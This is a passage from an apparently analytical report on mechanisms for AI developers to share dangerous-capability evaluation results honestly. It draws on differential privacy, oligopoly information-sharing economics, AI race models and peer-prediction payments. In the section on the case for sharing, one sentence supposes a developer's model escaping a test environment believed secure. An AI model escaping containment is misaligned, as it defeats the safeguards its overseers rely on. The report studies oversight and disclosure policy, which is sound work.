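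Combining more tests doesn't help either. If each developer submits ten scores and the mediator publishes the average of all 60, each developer still controls a sixth of the scores. A guarantee that protected each score separately would need only a tenth of the noise, but a developer could avoid its limits by changing all ten of its scores.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes another form of coarser disclosure, a proposal to divide information from biological safety tests into three tiers. Developers would publish some of it, share some only within trusted networks of experts, and keep the rest private. This could limit how far dangerous details spread. But the experts would receive those details without noise, so the tiers would not limit how much a false report could change what they believe.

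### Waiting before publishing

Delaying publication makes lying less valuable, because a company gains little by misleading its rivals about a model it released long ago. If publishing results a year late reduced the stake from $1 billion to $100 million, no company could gain more than $100 million by lying, even if the mediator published exact scores. At ε = 0.5, the theorem would lower that limit to $50 million, but the average of six scores would be as noisy as it was without the delay.

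Sharing results after a delay works well for research into testing methods. Developers could compare how much extra elicitation raised their scores last year, or whether last year's tests predicted how people later misused the models. But delayed results are of little use as an alarm. Given how far Astra outdid its predecessor on Sandbox Bench, a year-old score can badly understate what current models can do. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra only four weeks before releasing it, and a confidential exchange would have to reach rivals sooner than that to give them more notice.

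The mediator could also collect reports over a longer period. Six companies reporting every quarter for two years would produce 48 reports, eight from each. But for a guarantee that protects a company's whole record, this is the same as one report from each company.

### Adding more developers

The last option is to recruit more developers. The table for the noisy average suggests that 100 would be enough for some purposes, but current agreements among AI companies include far fewer.

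The Frontier Model Forum had six members in December 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Four of these six companies were already in the Forum.

The longest recent list is of signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta wasn't on the list.

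These three groups contain 24 distinct companies. With 24 players and ε = 0.2, the noise on the average would have a scale of 0.21. If the true average were 0.59, the published figure would still fall below 0.5 about a third of the time. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba belong to none of the three groups. They would be hard to bring in, because Forum members already exchange information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

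Many of the 24 would also have little to report. Black Forest Labs and Bria AI specialise in generating images, and Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the "small number of providers" with the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to have a frontier model, which it defines as one that outperforms every other model widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately set this standard below the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute, but it still excludes a company whose best model is worse than last year's leaders.

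Adding companies with predictable scores doesn't help anyone learn about the leaders, because it shrinks the leaders' effect on the average by the same factor as it shrinks the noise. Suppose 94 small developers, each known to score about 0.1, join the original six. At ε = 0.2, the noise scale falls from 0.83 to 0.05. If the six leaders all improve by 0.15, the average rises by 0.15 in the group of six and by 0.009 in the group of 100. Both increases are 18% of the noise scale for that group.

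Smaller developers have useful information about how quickly dangerous abilities spread. A government might want to know how many of 100 companies can now build models as dangerous as the leaders' models were a year ago. At ε = 0.2, the mediator could answer with an average error of five companies. If the true count were 40, the published count would usually be close enough to show that the ability had spread widely, and no single company would have much influence on the published count.

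Adding more developers wouldn't make the contest between the leaders a large game. If OpenAI brings forward a launch, Anthropic may lose just as many customers whether the mediator has six members or 100.

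## How does rivalry change what developers report and what they do with the answer?

The guarantees of Kearns and colleagues assume a large game and players with private values, but neither assumption fits the AI market well.

### One release can move every rival's revenue

A few companies sell most frontier AI. Until recently, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated both the consumer and the business market, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion.

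Their customers also switch easily. According to Ramp, which handles business spending for more than 70,000 American organisations, Anthropic's share among them grew from 41% in May to almost 44% in July, but OpenAI then began to grow faster, perhaps because developers liked its newest products (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Among consumers, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in June as more people chose Google's Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). In September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. An economist at Ramp said their price war was making it harder for both companies to profit (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

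Both companies could gain some customers without taking them from each other, because the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI rose from just over 50% in March to nearly 56% in July. But a competitor's launch or price cut can still take away much of what a developer would otherwise have earned.

The six-developer example implies a fairly large λ, the most that one player's action can change another's payoff. Developer D gains $200 million when its lie makes one or two rivals wait, so at least one rival's decision must be worth at least $100 million to D. On a stake of $1 billion, that makes λ at least 0.1.

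With six players, two actions, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, the learning algorithm must add noise with a scale of about 7 in a single round, although the losses that the noise hides only range from 0 to 1. With a million players and λ = 10⁻⁶, the scale would be 0.03.

### A rival's true results matter directly

Developer B's launch earns less if D's model is better, and an accident with D's model could bring new restrictions on everyone. The private-values assumption therefore fails, because it requires that D's test results affect B only through what D does.

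A company's results can matter before it releases anything. Pejic attributes a rise in Anthropic's share price, from about $82 to more than $110 in a week, partly to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Anthropic had also just joined a major stock index, so the effect of the news alone is unclear. A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money for computing, which helps a company build better models. This gives some support to the idea that a developer might overstate its abilities to impress investors.

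The proof of Theorem 1 would still work without private values, because a lie doesn't change anyone's true results. But the mediator may no longer be able to meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose B should launch if D's model is weak and hold back if it is strong. At ε = 0.5, privacy again limits the mediator's accuracy to 62%, so β, its probability of failure, is at least 0.38. The slack is then at least 0.88, or $880 million.

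A smaller ε makes the advice less accurate, and the slack can never fall below 0.5. Adding players doesn't help either if D's result alone still determines what is best for B. Even in a game that is large by Kearns and colleagues' definition, one player's information could determine what is best for another once values are no longer private.

The next table shows how D can profit from a false belief. B chooses between launching now and spending another quarter improving its model. D does best by releasing at once in every case, so its own advice never changes.

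| D's true model | If B launches now | If B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | B gets 0.7, D gets 0.5 | B gets 0.4, D gets 0.7 |
| Strong | B gets 0.2, D gets 0.5 | B gets 0.4, D gets 0.7 |

If D's model is weak and D says so, B launches and D gets $500 million. If D instead claims its model is strong and B believes it, B holds back and D gets $700 million. The lie earns D an extra $200 million and costs B $300 million.

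B may expect this and ignore D's report. If B thinks D's model is equally likely to be weak or strong, it launches, because launching is worth 0.45 on average and holding back is worth 0.4. With reliable reports, B would average 0.55, so distrust costs it $100 million on average. Distrust also means that a D with a strong model can't persuade B to hold back.

### When companies want to share

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s. In their models, each company learns something about demand or its own costs, shares it or keeps it secret, and then chooses its output or price. In most of these models, a company can hide its information but not falsify it.

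Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, considers two companies that sell substitutes and are uncertain about demand. If they compete on price, each does better by sharing its information, whatever the other does, because a competitor that learns demand is high will raise its price, which helps the company that shared. If they compete on quantity, each does better by keeping its information secret, because the competitor would respond to the same news by increasing its output, which hurts the company that shared. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, finds that secrecy is the only equilibrium when several companies compete on quantity, however closely their information is correlated.

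By contrast, a company that competes on quantity gains, on average, from committing to reveal its costs. If its costs are low, rivals who know this produce less, which leaves the company more of the market just when it can profit most. If its costs are high, they produce more, but the company has less business to lose.

Currarini and Feri's *Information sharing in oligopoly* explains these results with Raith's 1996 general model. In the model, a company always raises its expected profit by telling rivals about its own situation. Telling rivals about the rivals' own situation helps the company if they respond in a way that suits it, as when companies compete on price, and hurts it if they don't, as when companies compete on quantity.

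A dangerous-capability result contains both kinds of information. It shows how strong one developer's model is, which resembles information about costs. It may also show how dangerous the whole generation of models is, which affects every developer's plans. A developer would gladly share bad news that slowed its rivals down, but not news of an opportunity that made them hurry.

Companies might also agree to exchange information only with those that share their own. In Raith's model, if all n companies are uncertain about the same thing, such an agreement is profitable when

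(effect of a rival's output on a company's price) / (effect of the company's own output on that price) < 2/(n + 1)

The ratio is 1 for identical products and close to 0 for products that barely compete. The limit is 0.67 for two companies and 0.29 for six, so products in a larger group must differ more to stay below it. If business customers can replace one AI model with another as easily as Ramp's figures suggest, the ratio for six developers may be above the limit. Currarini and Feri show that pairs of companies can sometimes gain from sharing even when their products are identical.

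Whether companies share also depends on when they decide. In most of these models, they decide before they learn anything, much as a developer might sign an agreement before running its tests. If they can wait for their results and then prove them, secrecy can break down. If every developer wants to look strong, the one with the highest score reveals it, the next highest follows to avoid looking weaker than it is, and eventually silence implies a low score. If developers want to look safe, the same process starts with the lowest score. The process can fail if a company may not know its own result, because a developer could then avoid disclosure by claiming that it hadn't yet run the test.

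### Why they lie when nobody can check

The case for revealing costs fails if companies can make up the figures, as Ziv showed in 1993 for two companies that compete on quantity. Goltsman and Pavlov (2012) explain in *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* that each company would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its actual cost, so that its competitor would expect strong competition and produce less. Since every company would announce the same cost, competitors would learn nothing from the announcements. D has the same motive for claiming to have a strong model.

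Ziv's remedy was to attach an expense to each announcement, set so that only an honest company would want to pay it. Goltsman and Pavlov look for a cheaper solution. They prove that two companies talking for any fixed number of rounds can't make their announcements informative, unless a company's costs might be so high that it would shut down. But a mediator that passes on only part of what the companies tell it can sometimes get honest reports.

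In their example, the market price is 3 minus the total output. Each company produces at a cost of either 0 or 2 per unit, up to a fixed limit, which we set at 0.9 units. Suppose each company has low costs with probability 0.8. A low-cost company always produces as much as it can, so it gains nothing from knowing its competitor's costs. A high-cost company wants to know them, because it should produce 0.33 units against another high-cost company but only 0.05 against a low-cost one.

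The mediator makes an announcement only if both companies report high costs, and otherwise stays silent. An honest high-cost company can work out its competitor's costs from this. If it falsely reports low costs, its competitor may produce less, but the mediator always stays silent and the liar has to guess how much to produce. Its expected profit is:

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
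| Companies announce their costs to each other | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Companies report to the mediator | 0.024 | 0.018 |

Honesty is now strictly better, with only two companies, no payments and no noise. The mediator rewards an honest report with more useful information, and joint differential privacy also allows this kind of reward.

However, the scheme can fail if the odds change. If each company has low costs with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, a high-cost company expects 0.069 from lying and 0.057 from honesty. A mediator for AI developers would need a reasonable estimate of how likely each result was, and the developers would have to accept it. The scheme also works only if liars are worse off without the information they lose. D will release whatever it hears, so the mediator can't use information to reward it for honesty.

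### Honesty whatever the others know

The theorems of Kearns and colleagues do not need agreed odds, because they make honesty nearly the best choice for every combination of types. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows why it is so hard to make honesty exactly the best choice for every combination when participants' payoffs depend on one another's information.

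An organiser that can make payments and enforce decisions has more power than a mediator. Even such an organiser is limited when each participant's information has several dimensions, such as separate results for cyberattacks and biology. For almost all payoffs that depend on everyone's information, the only rules that work without randomness choose the same outcome whatever people report. Such a rule might tell everyone to wait regardless of the test results.

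Suppose a rule tells everyone to wait if the results look bad enough and to release otherwise. A small lie could move D across the dividing line, so D will report honestly only if it is indifferent between the two outcomes everywhere on that line, once any payment is included. Jehiel and colleagues show that this requires the participants to agree on certain trade-offs. If D thinks that a rise of 0.02 in its cyber score offsets a fall of 0.01 in its biology score, B must think so too. Companies with different products and customers would rarely agree so exactly.

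The theorem doesn't rule out mediators that use randomness or make honesty only approximately optimal. It also doesn't cover the six-developer example, where each developer has only one score. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), a follow-up by the same economists, gives an example that succeeds under the weaker requirement that participants' choices be optimal given what the mechanism lets them learn. How much the mediator reveals can therefore determine whether honesty is possible.

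### Competitors who train models together

Companies sometimes want to pool what they learn from their data without sharing the data itself. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple version of this problem, in which N competitors want to estimate the same average. Each calculates an average from its own data and reports it to a server, which publishes the mean of all the reports.

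A competitor's reward is the average squared error of the others' final estimates, minus w times its own squared error. When w is large, the competitor cares mostly about its own accuracy. A competitor that lies knows how much it distorted its report, so it can correct the published mean for its own use, while the others can't. The others can give more weight to their own data, but as long as they give the published mean any weight, some competitor gains by distorting its report further. Dorner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in which every competitor's distortion stays finite.

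They then add a penalty. Each competitor pays C times the squared distance between its report and the mean, and the others share the money equally. When everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average.

With six competitors, suppose one adds random noise with variance v to its report. This changes the mean by a sixth of the noise, which raises the others' squared errors by v/36. The liar's penalty rises by 25Cv/36. It gets back Cv/36 because its noise also moves the mean away from the other reports. The net cost is 24Cv/36, so lying doesn't pay if C is greater than 1/24. The general condition is

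C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1)

With two competitors, both reports are always equally far from the mean, so no penalty based on that distance can work. With six competitors, an honest one also prefers joining to working alone if w is above 0.24 and the other five take part honestly.

Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without payments, in which the server sends a less accurate answer to anyone whose report is far from the mean. Their original proof missed a loophole, which they found when they tried to formalise the proof with the help of a language model. A bad answer doesn't hurt a competitor that plans to ignore it, so that competitor can lie without limit. The corrected theorem requires every competitor to give the server's answer at least some weight. Among AI developers, the leader could fail to meet this condition, because it may have the least to learn from the others.

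In simulations, Dorner and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters and Twitter posts, with a third of the participants adding noise to their updates. When the penalty was large enough, those participants did best by adding almost no noise. Honest participants usually paid very little, even though their data differed.

For dangerous-capability results, the main weakness is that the penalty falls most heavily on unusual reports. If one developer's model scores 0.9 and the other five score 0.2, that developer pays 25 times as much as each of the others before the money is redistributed. Dorner and colleagues rule out strategies that use other knowledge of the true mean. But a developer that knows it is ahead of its rivals could pay less by reporting a lower score, and its result is the one the others most need to hear.

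### Does knowing rivals' progress make a race safer?

Honest reports make the world safer only if developers become more careful when they learn the results. They might become less careful instead, since the mediator generally can't choose which equilibrium they reach.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

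A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the teams' enmity. If h is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Investors who owned shares in several developers might make h smaller.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. A small cut of x in safety raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × h. The cut also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(hn), or at full safety if that is more than 1.
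- If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(hn − h + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows every capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/h, up to 1. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety enough to catch up.

For six teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

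| Enmity (h) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 76% | 72% |

Honest sharing would move developers from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. In the first two rows, this greatly increases the danger, because the leader often discovers that another team is close behind. In the third row, skipping precautions gives a team such a large advantage that the risk is already high, and sharing reduces it slightly.

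If the scores in the six-developer example measured capability in this model, A would learn that B was only 0.08 behind. With enmity at 0.5, A would then choose a safety level of 0.16, which means an 84% chance of disaster. A would take every precaution at that level of enmity if its lead were 0.5 or more.

In this model, the team that is slightly ahead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add an element of luck. They study two states developing a dangerous military technology. If their capability minus safety is k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

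e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

In this model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, the second effect can outweigh the first, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting safety, and sharing information makes the race safer. In one of the illustrations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the switch between these outcomes happens at m = 6. An earlier version of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same result to AI.

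A lead in the ordinary market for AI doesn't look very decisive. Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar shares of Ramp's customers, and a company that falls behind one month can recover with its next model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development more as a contest in which the first company to reach certain capabilities takes most of the rewards. It warns that news of a rival's breakthrough can lead developers to cut planned safety tests short. This might happen if a company expected its models to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up.

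September's releases are only weak evidence of how developers respond. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI launched their models shortly after both called for a slowdown at the frontier. But these were cheaper models, not large advances, and Anthropic said its model had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far.

Both race models count only the winner's precautions, but several AI developers release dangerous models whether or not they are first. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. If neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides' precautions matter equally, each side chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered,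 unless the upper limit on safety applies.

### The case for sharing

Secrecy also has risks, because people who don't know how much progress their rivals have made may overestimate it. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take atomic weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the Americans discovered that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their own 40. Even so, the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

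Khrushchev's bluff also shows that overstating progress can backfire. D expects a false claim to make B hold back, but B might respond by working faster and testing less. A developer that understood this would have less reason to exaggerate but more reason to hide real progress.

Openness didn't always calm these races. When the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviets were ahead in space, the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a similar race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show which pattern is more common.

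Other models suggest that companies could agree on what to do with the information. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some of its discoveries in return for the trailing side's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it holds only for some sizes of lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a trailing state will often avoid a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is only moderately hostile to the leader or isn't very capable. Learning about a rival's lead therefore wouldn't necessarily make such a state reckless.

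Sharing could also make cooperation on safety easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would promote secrecy and make it much harder for them to work together on essential safety research. Companies that wanted to slow down together would need to know roughly how far ahead the others were.

The best argument for sharing dangerous-capability results is that they help developers learn how likely a disaster is. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this out, because the teams in these models already know the likelihood of disaster at each level of safety. Real developers have to find it out, which is the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation. If A's model escaped from a test environment that everyone considered secure, the other five developers would have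 good reason to strengthen their own, even if they also learned that A was ahead.

A mediator could try to pass on the warning without revealing the ranking. It might tell developers which safeguard had failed and on what kind of task, but leave out the score, the date and the company's name. This would probably work best for faults that both weak and strong models can exploit. If only a very advanced model could have broken the safeguard, the warning would reveal that someone had built one, and with six developers the others might easily guess who.

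## What changes when developers' results move together?

AI developers build on much of the same research and hardware, so when one of them crosses a danger line, others may be close behind. Unlike many statistical results, the honesty theorem doesn't require independent data, because Kearns and colleagues limit the gain from lying for every combination of types, however likely each one is. Even if all six developers always had identical results, the theorem would cover the case in which D alone reports something different.

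Correlation between developers' results weakens the privacy each developer gets in practice. It also lets a mediator test one developer's report against another's, a check that the honesty theorem doesn't rely on.

### What an observer can infer

Suppose the mediator counts the developers over the danger line, adds Laplace noise with scale 2 (ε = 0.5), and publishes the result. If the six results are independent, the published count can multiply an observer's odds that D is over the line by at most e^0.5, or 1.65.

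Suppose the six results are always the same, so the true count is either 0 or 6. The published count is 6 or more half the time if all six developers are over the line, but only 2.5% of the time if none is. Seeing such a count therefore multiplies the observer's odds that all six are over the line by 20, which is e^3, or e^(6 × 0.5). The noise is large enough to hide one report, but the observer can learn about D from all six reports because they are the same.

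Kifer and Machanavajjhala described this problem in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). In one example, a disease is so contagious that either all ten members of a family have it or none do. A noisy count of cases at the family's address can reveal whether a particular member is ill. They also proved that no method can both give useful answers and protect people against every possible pattern in the data. Any promise about what an observer can infer therefore depends on assumptions about how the data arose.

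Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure how much privacy is lost when people's data are correlated. A mechanism has inferential privacy ν if its output never multiplies an observer's odds about one person's data by more than e^ν. For an ε-differentially private mechanism, ν is at most ε when people's data are independent, but it can reach nε when n people have identical data.

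Their formula also covers cases in between, as long as the results are positively affiliated. This means that one high result makes another more likely, whatever the remaining results are. Let Z be the number of other developers below the line. The odds that D is over the line can then rise by a factor of up to

e^ε × (average of e^(−εZ) if D is over the line) / (average of e^(−εZ) if D is not)

Suppose that half of all model generations are strong and half are weak. Each developer is over the line with probability 94.6% in a strong generation and 25.4% in a weak one, independently of the others. Overall, a developer has a 60% chance of being over the line. If D is over it, any given rival has an 80% chance of being over it too, and if D is not, the rival's chance is 30%. The two averages in the formula are 0.746 and 0.224, which gives a factor of 5.5:

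| Relation between the six results | Largest change in the odds (ε = 0.5) | Highest confidence that D is over the line, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.65 | 71% |
| Strong and weak generations | 5.5 | 89% |
| Always identical | 20 | 97% |

An ordinary noisy count reaches these limits. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that when results are positively affiliated, no other mechanism with the same ε can reveal more.

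D can't protect itself by refusing to report, because if the results are always identical, a noisy count of the other five can still raise an observer's confidence to 95%. Differential privacy still guarantees that D's own report adds little, but this may not comfort a company that wants to keep its result secret. To bring the factor for identical results back to 1.65, the mediator would have to reduce ε to 0.083, which would give the noise on a count of six a scale of 12.

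Weak correlation reduces privacy much less. To define the influence of one result on another, Ghosh and Kleinberg take the largest factor by which the first can change the probability of the second when all the other results stay the same. The influence is half the natural logarithm of that factor. If the influences on each developer add up to at most 1 − g, for some g above zero, then ν is at most 2ε/g. With a total influence of 0.5 and ε = 0.5, ν is at most 2, so the odds can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

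The example with strong and weak generations is far outside this safe range. D has a 60% chance of being below the line if three of its five rivals are over it, but only a 10% chance if four are. One rival can change the probability by a factor of 6, which is an influence of 0.9. The five influences add up to 4.5.

Rivals may learn less from the mediator's output than outsiders do, because they already have their own results. A developer that is over the line starts out 80% confident that D is too. An observer who already knows whether the generation is strong or weak can't learn more about D from the other reports, so the largest factor returns to 1.65.

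### How closely do developers track one another?

The leading developers' models have similar general capabilities. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481, a gap that means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, in sixth place with 1,424 points, would win 39% of its comparisons with Anthropic.

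Leads are also short. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but as of July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months. Globaia, a website that charts the same data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record has passed from one developer to another. Gaps are longer outside the leading group. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

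There is less evidence on whether developers' dangerous-capability results move together. In 2025, several companies strengthened their safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found separately in 2026 fit the same pattern. But companies may also reach similar conclusions because they are similarly cautious when a test is unclear.

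A three-month lead is still long enough to matter. OpenAI gave only four weeks' public warning before releasing Astra, so a developer could be the only one over a danger line for the whole period when a warning would be most useful.

To check reports, a mediator needs a surprising result at one company to make a similar surprise at another more likely. A shared upward trend isn't enough. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, and every developer can see this. If D already expects its rivals to cross the line by spring, it may learn nothing new about them from its own result. Public leaderboards don't show whether surprises at different companies are linked.

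The companies are also connected through investors, suppliers and staff. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Google and Amazon became major investors in it. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft already owned about 27% of OpenAI, and Nvidia sold chips to most of the industry.

Common ownership might discourage developers from deceiving one another but encourage them to mislead the mediator together, which joint differential privacy does less to prevent. In the earlier example of two rivals, D's false claim to have a strong model earned it $200 million and cost B $300 million. An investor with equal shares in both companies would lose from that lie, but could gain if B and D both understated their results to avoid expensive safeguards.

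### Paying developers to predict one another

Peer prediction pays a participant according to how well its report predicts another participant's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases where nobody can check the truth directly, such as customers' experiences of a product.

Suppose each developer reports "high" if it is over the danger line and "low" if it isn't. As in the example with strong and weak generations, a rival is high with probability 0.8 if D is high and 0.3 if D is low. The mediator knows these odds, so it treats a report of "high" from D as a forecast of q = 0.8 and a report of "low" as a forecast of q = 0.3. It then picks another developer as D's peer and pays D using a quadratic score, of the kind that *Truthful Linear Regression* describes:

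- a − b(1 − q)² if the peer reports "high"
- a − bq² if the peer reports "low"

Here b sets the scale of the payments, and a moves them all up or down by the same amount. If the peer's true chance of being high is p, D loses b(p − q)² on average by forecasting q instead of p. A lie changes the forecast by 0.5, so it costs D an average of 0.25b. To offset a gain of $200 million from lying, b must be at least $800 million.

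With a = $144 million, honest developers receive nothing on average, and the payments are as follows:

| D's report | Peer reports "high" | Peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | D receives $112 million | D pays $368 million |
| Low | D pays $248 million | D receives $72 million |

If D's result is high and D reports it as high, D receives $16 million on average. If D reports "low" instead, it pays $184 million on average, which is $200 million worse.

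The required b rises quickly as the correlation weakens. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, a lie would cost only 0.01b, and b would have to be $20 billion.

Honest developers can also lose a lot of money. In the six-developer example, A, B and C are high and the others are low. A has a 40% chance of a high peer, so it pays an average of $176 million even if everyone is honest. D, E and F pay an average of $120 million each. Under the assumed odds, an even split like this has only a 7% chance, but companies might not accept the risk. The mediator could ensure that nobody ever paid by raising *a* to $512 million, but the six developers would then receive about $2.2 billion in total each round.

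A developer that knows it is ahead has a stronger objection. Suppose A is over the line and thinks its peer has only a 20% chance of being over it too. An honest report would cost A an average of $272 million, while a report of "low" would earn it $8 million. With these payments, a developer over the line does better by lying whenever it thinks the chance that its peer is also over is below 55%, even if it gains nothing else from the lie. Dorner and colleagues' penalty for unusual reports has the same weakness.

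### Bets that only an honest developer would accept

Economists used correlated information to obtain honest reports long before peer prediction. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied a seller whose bidders know things about one another that the seller doesn't. They found exactly when the seller can use that knowledge to earn as much, on average, as if it knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

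The basic technique is to attach a bet on the other participants' reports to each possible report. The bet should be fair for someone who is honest and a bad deal for anyone else. For D, the mediator could use these bets:

- A developer that reports "low" receives $120 million if its peer is low and pays $280 million if its peer is high.
- A developer that reports "high" receives $80 million if its peer is high and pays $320 million if its peer is low.

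Each bet is worth zero on average to an honest developer and loses a liar $200 million. The quadratic score instead leaves a developer that honestly reports a high result $16 million ahead, and one that honestly reports a low result $24 million behind. According to *Elicitability* (2025), Cremer and McLean didn't use a quadratic score because it gives limited control over average payments.

With more than two possible results, the beliefs that go with the different results must be linearly independent, meaning that no result's probabilities for the other reports can be written as a sum of multiples of those for other results. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) explains that an organiser can then, in theory, make honesty compatible with any rule for choosing an outcome. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Jehiel and colleagues, who require honesty to be best for every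 combination of results, because here it only has to be best on average under probabilities that everyone accepts.

These bets depend on participants being able and willing to lose money. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits Robert with showing that the seller can't extract the full surplus if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is also generally impossible if the seller must guarantee that nobody ends up worse off after the reports are in. The largest developers might be able to afford a $320 million loss, but a smaller one might not.

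A developer's beliefs about its rivals may also reveal too little about its own situation. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that Cremer and McLean's result depends heavily on which priors one allows. Two developers could have the same beliefs about their rivals even though only one had found a dangerous ability through a private training method, and no bet on the rivals' reports could then tell the two apart.

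### When one report adds little

Payments can be much smaller if a single report rarely changes the conclusion. McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, call a participant informationally small if its report adds little to what the others' reports already show. Formally, a participant's informational size is the smallest v such that, whatever it has observed, a lie has at most probability v of moving the estimated probabilities by more than v.

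Being informationally small is different from having little effect on others' payoffs, as in a large game. A participant can know the answer almost perfectly and still be informationally small because the others know it too.

*Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2003) describes three oil prospectors bidding for the right to drill on a piece of land. Each runs a private test that shows whether there is much oil or little, and reports the result. The highest bidder's price depends on all three reports, so a prospector could lower it by falsely reporting little oil. To discourage this, the seller pays a small reward to everyone whose report matches the majority.

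The same idea could apply to three developers that have each tested whether a new training method produces dangerous abilities. Suppose the method is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and their tests make independent errors. A developer gains $200 million if its lie changes the majority verdict and nothing otherwise:

| Accuracy of each test | Chance that a lie changes the verdict | Average share of the reward a liar gives up | Reward needed |
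|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 4% | $2.4 billion |
| 80% | 32% | 36% | $178 million |
| 95% | 9.5% | 81% | $23 million |

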